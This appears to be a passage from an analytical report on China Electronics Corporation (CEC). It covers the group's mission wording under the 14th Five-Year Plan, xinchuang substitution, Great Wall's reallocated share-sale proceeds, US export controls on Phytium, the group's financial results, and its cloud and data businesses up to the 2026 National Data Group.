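China Daily reported in 2019 that CEC had 20 "affiliated companies", alongside figures from 2016. If these are the same kind of company as the 26, the Great Wall reorganisation explains part of the difference. Besides closing Great Wall Information, CEC absorbed two holding companies that had stood between it and Great Wall Computer. That simplified the chain of ownership without ending any business. The number of listed companies that CEC controlled also fell from 15 to 14 between the two counts, which fits the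 closure of Great Wall Information.

CEC kept most of the large listed businesses that did not fit its mission. The clearest case is TPV, whose 2015 sales of roughly 69 billion yuan were about a third of CEC's total. The merger only moved Great Wall's stake in TPV to the parent. At the end of 2020 CEC still held shares in the display makers IRICO (彩虹) and Huadong Electronics (华东电子), a property group and a new-energy company. The list of holdings covers only stakes in listed companies, so it does not show whether those companies had sold factories or what became of CEC's unlisted trading businesses.

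## The mission under the 14th Five-Year Plan and since, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission issued the informatization plan for 2021 to 2025, *“十四五”国家信息化规划* (2021). The commission said the security and stability of China's information technology supply chains faced severe challenges. It reported breakthroughs in some chips and basic software since 2016 but still listed core technology as one of the country's conspicuous weaknesses.

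The State Council's plan for 2016 to 2020 treated processors and operating systems as separate items. The new plan calls for Chinese companies to develop them together, with common interface standards, so that a supplier can test a product once and sell it in several markets. This approach is very close to the idea behind CEC's PK system. It also suits Huawei, which has its own Kunpeng processors and started the openEuler operating system.

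The range of intended customers also grew. The earlier plan had called for party and government offices to use "secure and reliable" technology in their document systems. The commission now wanted government services, telecommunications, finance, healthcare, energy, construction and manufacturing to join the "domestic core technology ecosystem". The programme to replace foreign computers and software in these sectors is known as xinchuang (信创), and it gave CEC a much larger potential market.

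Data had its own chapter. The commission called it a new factor of production, like land or labour, and asked for rules on who owns it, how to price it and how to trade it safely.

The plan again has no numerical target for Chinese processors or operating systems, and its chip section no longer includes the nanometre goals set in 2016. The closest indicator is research spending by makers of computers and communications equipment, which was to rise from 2.35 to 3.2 percent. None of the plan's targets is binding.

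The commission said that China had met the main targets of the previous plan, but its table casts doubt on this. IT projects were supposed to reach 5 percent of fixed-asset investment by 2020, and the table gives 3.5 percent for 2019. The leadership's 2016 strategy set a target of 12 trillion yuan for spending on information goods and services by 2025, but the new target was 7.5 trillion. Unless the definitions changed, planners had become much less ambitious.

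### New words for the mission

In December 2020, CEC began to move away from the sporting metaphor of a "national team", starting with the phrase "core force and organising platform". By September 2022 the group had a slogan for the 14th plan, 坚底强链, roughly "firm base, strong chain". Its subsidiary Shenzhen Sangda (深桑达) quotes the slogan in *公开发行可转换公司债券募集资金使用的可行性分析报告* (2022), a study for a proposed convertible bond.

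In a July 2025 disclosure about its stake in China Software, *中国软件与技术服务股份有限公司详式权益变动报告书*, CEC told investors that it was building a "strategic science and technology force" (战略科技力量) for the national cybersecurity and informatization cause. It listed three core tasks: supporting modern government with digital technology, serving the digital economy and, last, protecting national network security, where the mission began.

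The new phrase, "national strategic science and technology force", has a more official origin than "national team". China's general Five-Year Plan of March 2021 uses it for the laboratories, universities and companies that the state relies on for research. But CEC uses the verb 打造, "to build", so its sentence states an aim, and many other organisations can use the same words.

It is unclear whether CEC still calls itself the "national team" in 2026. Its July 2025 description of its business omits the phrase, but so does its 2021 bond report, so the phrase's absence from a formal filing is weak evidence that CEC has dropped it. No CEC statement of its mission under the 15th Five-Year Plan has been found.

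### Shenzhen, new shareholders and an empty post

CEC had moved its headquarters to Shenzhen by the time it prepared the notes to its 2022 accounts, but it kept its registered address in Beijing. In July 2025 it listed all 13 of its directors and senior officers as long-term residents of Shenzhen. Great Wall, Sangda and China Electronics Co., Ltd., the subsidiary that holds most of the group's businesses, are also in Shenzhen.

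That subsidiary had also taken in outside shareholders. According to the July 2025 disclosure, CEC's share had fallen to 81.66 percent and China Mobile held 5.64 percent. The space group CASC held a smaller stake, as did investment arms of China Telecom, China Unicom and the state shipbuilder. Most of the outside money came from other central enterprises, despite the talk of mixed ownership.

The subsidiary had meanwhile become the controlling shareholder of China Software, which brought the operating system business inside the new platform.

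CEC had no general manager at the end of the 14th plan and the start of the 15th. The July 2025 list of officers includes none. A year later 吴 (2026), a reporter for the trade site 运营商财经网, wrote in *中国电信集团原副总经理李峻职位再调整 升中国电子集团总经理* that Li Jun had taken the job after it had been vacant for more than a year. Li had run CEC's planning and technology department before holding senior posts at China Telecom and CASC. CEC had a chairman and several deputy general managers throughout, so the vacancy did not necessarily stop any project.

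### Money for computers and operating systems

Great Wall raised 3.99 billion yuan in January 2022 by selling 285.6 million new shares at 13.96 yuan each. Two CEC subsidiaries bought 1.1 billion yuan's worth, according to Great Wall's report on the sale. The other buyers included state investment funds, the arms company Norinco and a maker of electric tricycles.

The plans for the money did not last. In July 2025 Great Wall's board declared some projects finished, suspended others and redirected part of the funds. A set of notices from 中国长城 (2026) gives the new allocation:

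| Use (million yuan, after costs) | January 2022 | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Production lines for Chinese-made computers | 1,300 | 353 |
| Xinchuang cloud demonstration | 700 | none |
| Research on key chips | 300 | none |
| Laboratory for secure and special-purpose computers | 200 | 138 |
| Special equipment, underwater and long-wave systems | 600 | 600 |
| Electric vehicle parts and chargers | 200 | none |
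| Power supplies for AI servers | none | 200 |
| Seabed observation network in the South China Sea | none | 238 |
| Working capital | 675 | 1,185 |
| Not yet assigned | none | 1,261 |

Great Wall cut the most funding from the projects closest to CEC's mission, but kept full funding for special equipment and for underwater and long-wave systems. Its production lines may have cost less to build than it expected, but a shortage of orders could also explain the cuts, and Great Wall was losing money.

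The power supplies are the clearest AI project in these documents. But they work equally well with foreign processors, so the project does little for self-reliance in chips.

In 2025 CEC and a wholly owned subsidiary paid 2 billion yuan for all 90.1 million new shares that China Software issued, at 22.19 yuan each. The money was for the next generation of the operating system and for a version that runs cloud servers. The purchase raised the group's stake from 36.16 to 42.29 percent, close to its level in mid-2021. The buyers cannot sell the new shares for three years.

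Other xinchuang money was going back to investors. In September 2024, China Software's board approved cutting the paid-in capital of an investment partnership called the "Xinchuang Community" (信创共同体) from 2.4 billion yuan to 920 million. China Software and Kylin Software were to get back 216 million yuan between them.

### US restrictions

In August 2020, the US Defense Department put CEC on its list of companies linked to the Chinese military. An executive order that November barred Americans from investing in the listed companies.

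In April 2021 the US Commerce Department put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, saying they helped build supercomputers for the military and for weapons programmes. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods or technology. In October 2022 the department extended the licence requirement for Phytium and 27 others to many products made abroad with American technology.

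The press reported in April 2021 that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Phytium's chips, had stopped taking new orders from Phytium. Phytium's reliance on an outside factory had become the weak point in "intrinsic security".

Phytium survived and had revenue of 2.53 billion yuan in 2025. It could hardly have earned that from chips stockpiled four years earlier. Its most likely new source is a factory in mainland China, possibly using an older process, but Great Wall does not name one in its notices.

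In December 2024 the Commerce Department also listed Empyrean (华大九天), which makes software for designing chips. CEC held 34 percent of it in July 2025.

Another CEC company, CECport (中电港), openly depends on American suppliers. It distributes chips for foreign makers including AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. In its 2023 prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在主板上市招股意向书*, the company warned that trade controls could stop it buying some foreign products. The foreign lines it was authorised to distribute brought in 28 percent of its main revenue in 2019 and just under 20 percent in the first half of 2022.

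### Revenue, profit and rivals

CEC's profits rose sharply in 2024, but hardly any of that came from the businesses at the centre of its mission. The figures below combine the July 2025 disclosure with 中国长城's 2026 notices:

| Billion yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEC, revenue | 270.7 | 249.9 | 266.0 | 187.9 |
| CEC, profit before tax | 3.1 | 6.8 | 16.6 | 3.5 |
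| China Electronics Co., Ltd., profit before tax | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.5 | not given |

China Electronics Co., Ltd. brought in nearly all of the group's revenue in 2024 but made a net loss of 852 million yuan, while CEC as a whole made a net profit of 15.1 billion. About 16 billion yuan of profit must therefore have come from elsewhere in the group. A one-off gain, such as the sale or revaluation of a large holding, would explain this better than ordinary operations, and would also fit the lower profit in 2025.

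Great Wall lost 977 million yuan in 2023, 1.48 billion in 2024 and 56 million in 2025. The 2025 loss included write-downs of 489 million, mostly on inventory that had fallen in value. China Software made a net profit of 237 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 5.1 billion, and Phytium made 79 million.

These companies are small compared with the rest of CEC. The subsidiary that controls CECport had revenue of 90.9 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, nearly half of the group's total before subtracting sales between CEC companies. The monitor maker TPV had revenue of 38.9 billion yuan and lost 1.1 billion. Trading electronic components, many of them other companies' chips, was still CEC's largest business by revenue.

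It is also doubtful that CEC controls Phytium. In the 2026 notices, Great Wall describes China Software and TPV as companies "under the same actual controller", meaning CEC, but lists Phytium among "associates and other related parties". CEC still has considerable influence over Phytium, since Phytium's legal representative, Dai Xiangtao, also sits on Great Wall's board.

Great Wall bought 335 million yuan of goods from Phytium in 2025, equal to about 13 percent of Phytium's revenue. Phytium presumably made most of its remaining sales to other computer makers, as an alliance on the Wintel model requires. Great Wall's purchases are growing. They reached 212 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, and the company allowed for up to 1 billion over the year. Such ceilings often prove too high. Sales to Sangda in 2025, for example, were 60 percent below forecast. But purchases from Phytium had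 exceeded their ceiling.

Phytium's position against its rivals is harder to measure. In 2019 陆 and colleagues estimated that CEC held half the market for Chinese processors, but no equally clear estimate for recent years has turned up. Huawei does not report Kunpeng sales separately. Hygon, whose chips use the same x86 instruction set as Intel's, reported revenue of about 9.2 billion yuan in 2024, more than three times Phytium's revenue in 2025. Hygon also sells AI accelerators, so these figures do not show the two companies' relative shares of the processor market. But Hygon's processors have an advantage with banks and other companies that own years of x86 software, because the chips can run much of that software without it being rebuilt.

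### Cloud and data

A government cloud is a shared set of servers on which a city's departments run their systems. CEC entered this business in 2020 through Sangda, which built its platform on PKS. By September 2022 Sangda counted 32 government clouds in 16 provinces and planned to be in 100 cities by 2025. It also sold an x86 version of one of its server products, evidently because some customers were not ready to give up Intel-compatible machines.

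Much of Sangda's business was outside the cloud. The bond it proposed that month, for up to 2.15 billion yuan, set aside 1 billion for construction work on two chip factories, 600 million for repaying loans and 550 million for the cloud. Sangda lost 266 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, but its accounts include so much construction that the loss is weak evidence of how the cloud business performed. It is unknown whether it reached 100 cities.

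In July 2025 CEC owned all of 中电数据产业集团, a data company with 3 billion yuan of registered capital, along with 51 percent of Digital Hunan and 33 percent of Digital Guangdong. The two provincial companies build and maintain digital government systems, which brings them close to government data. They also "operate" data, which in practice means preparing public records for other organisations to use. This work closely followed the 14th Five-Year Plan, and CEC could reasonably hope for a national role in it.

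The state gave that role to a new company. On 20 October 2026 it opened the National Data Group, a central enterprise whose main business is developing and using data resources, as reported in C114通信网's *国家数据集团正式挂牌成立 国资委央企名录排第28位* (2026). CEC is not one of the investors, which are the State Council, the authorities of the Xiong'an New Area near Beijing, the three big telecommunications companies and the two national power grid companies.

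The choice of investors makes sense if the purpose is to pool data. Telecommunications and grid companies hold records on almost every household and business in China, whereas CEC mostly looks after systems whose data belong to someone else. The new group may well hire CEC or buy its servers. But the party leadership and the State Council decided to found the new group, and the state defined its national task. CEC has never been able to show either kind of backing for the title "national team".
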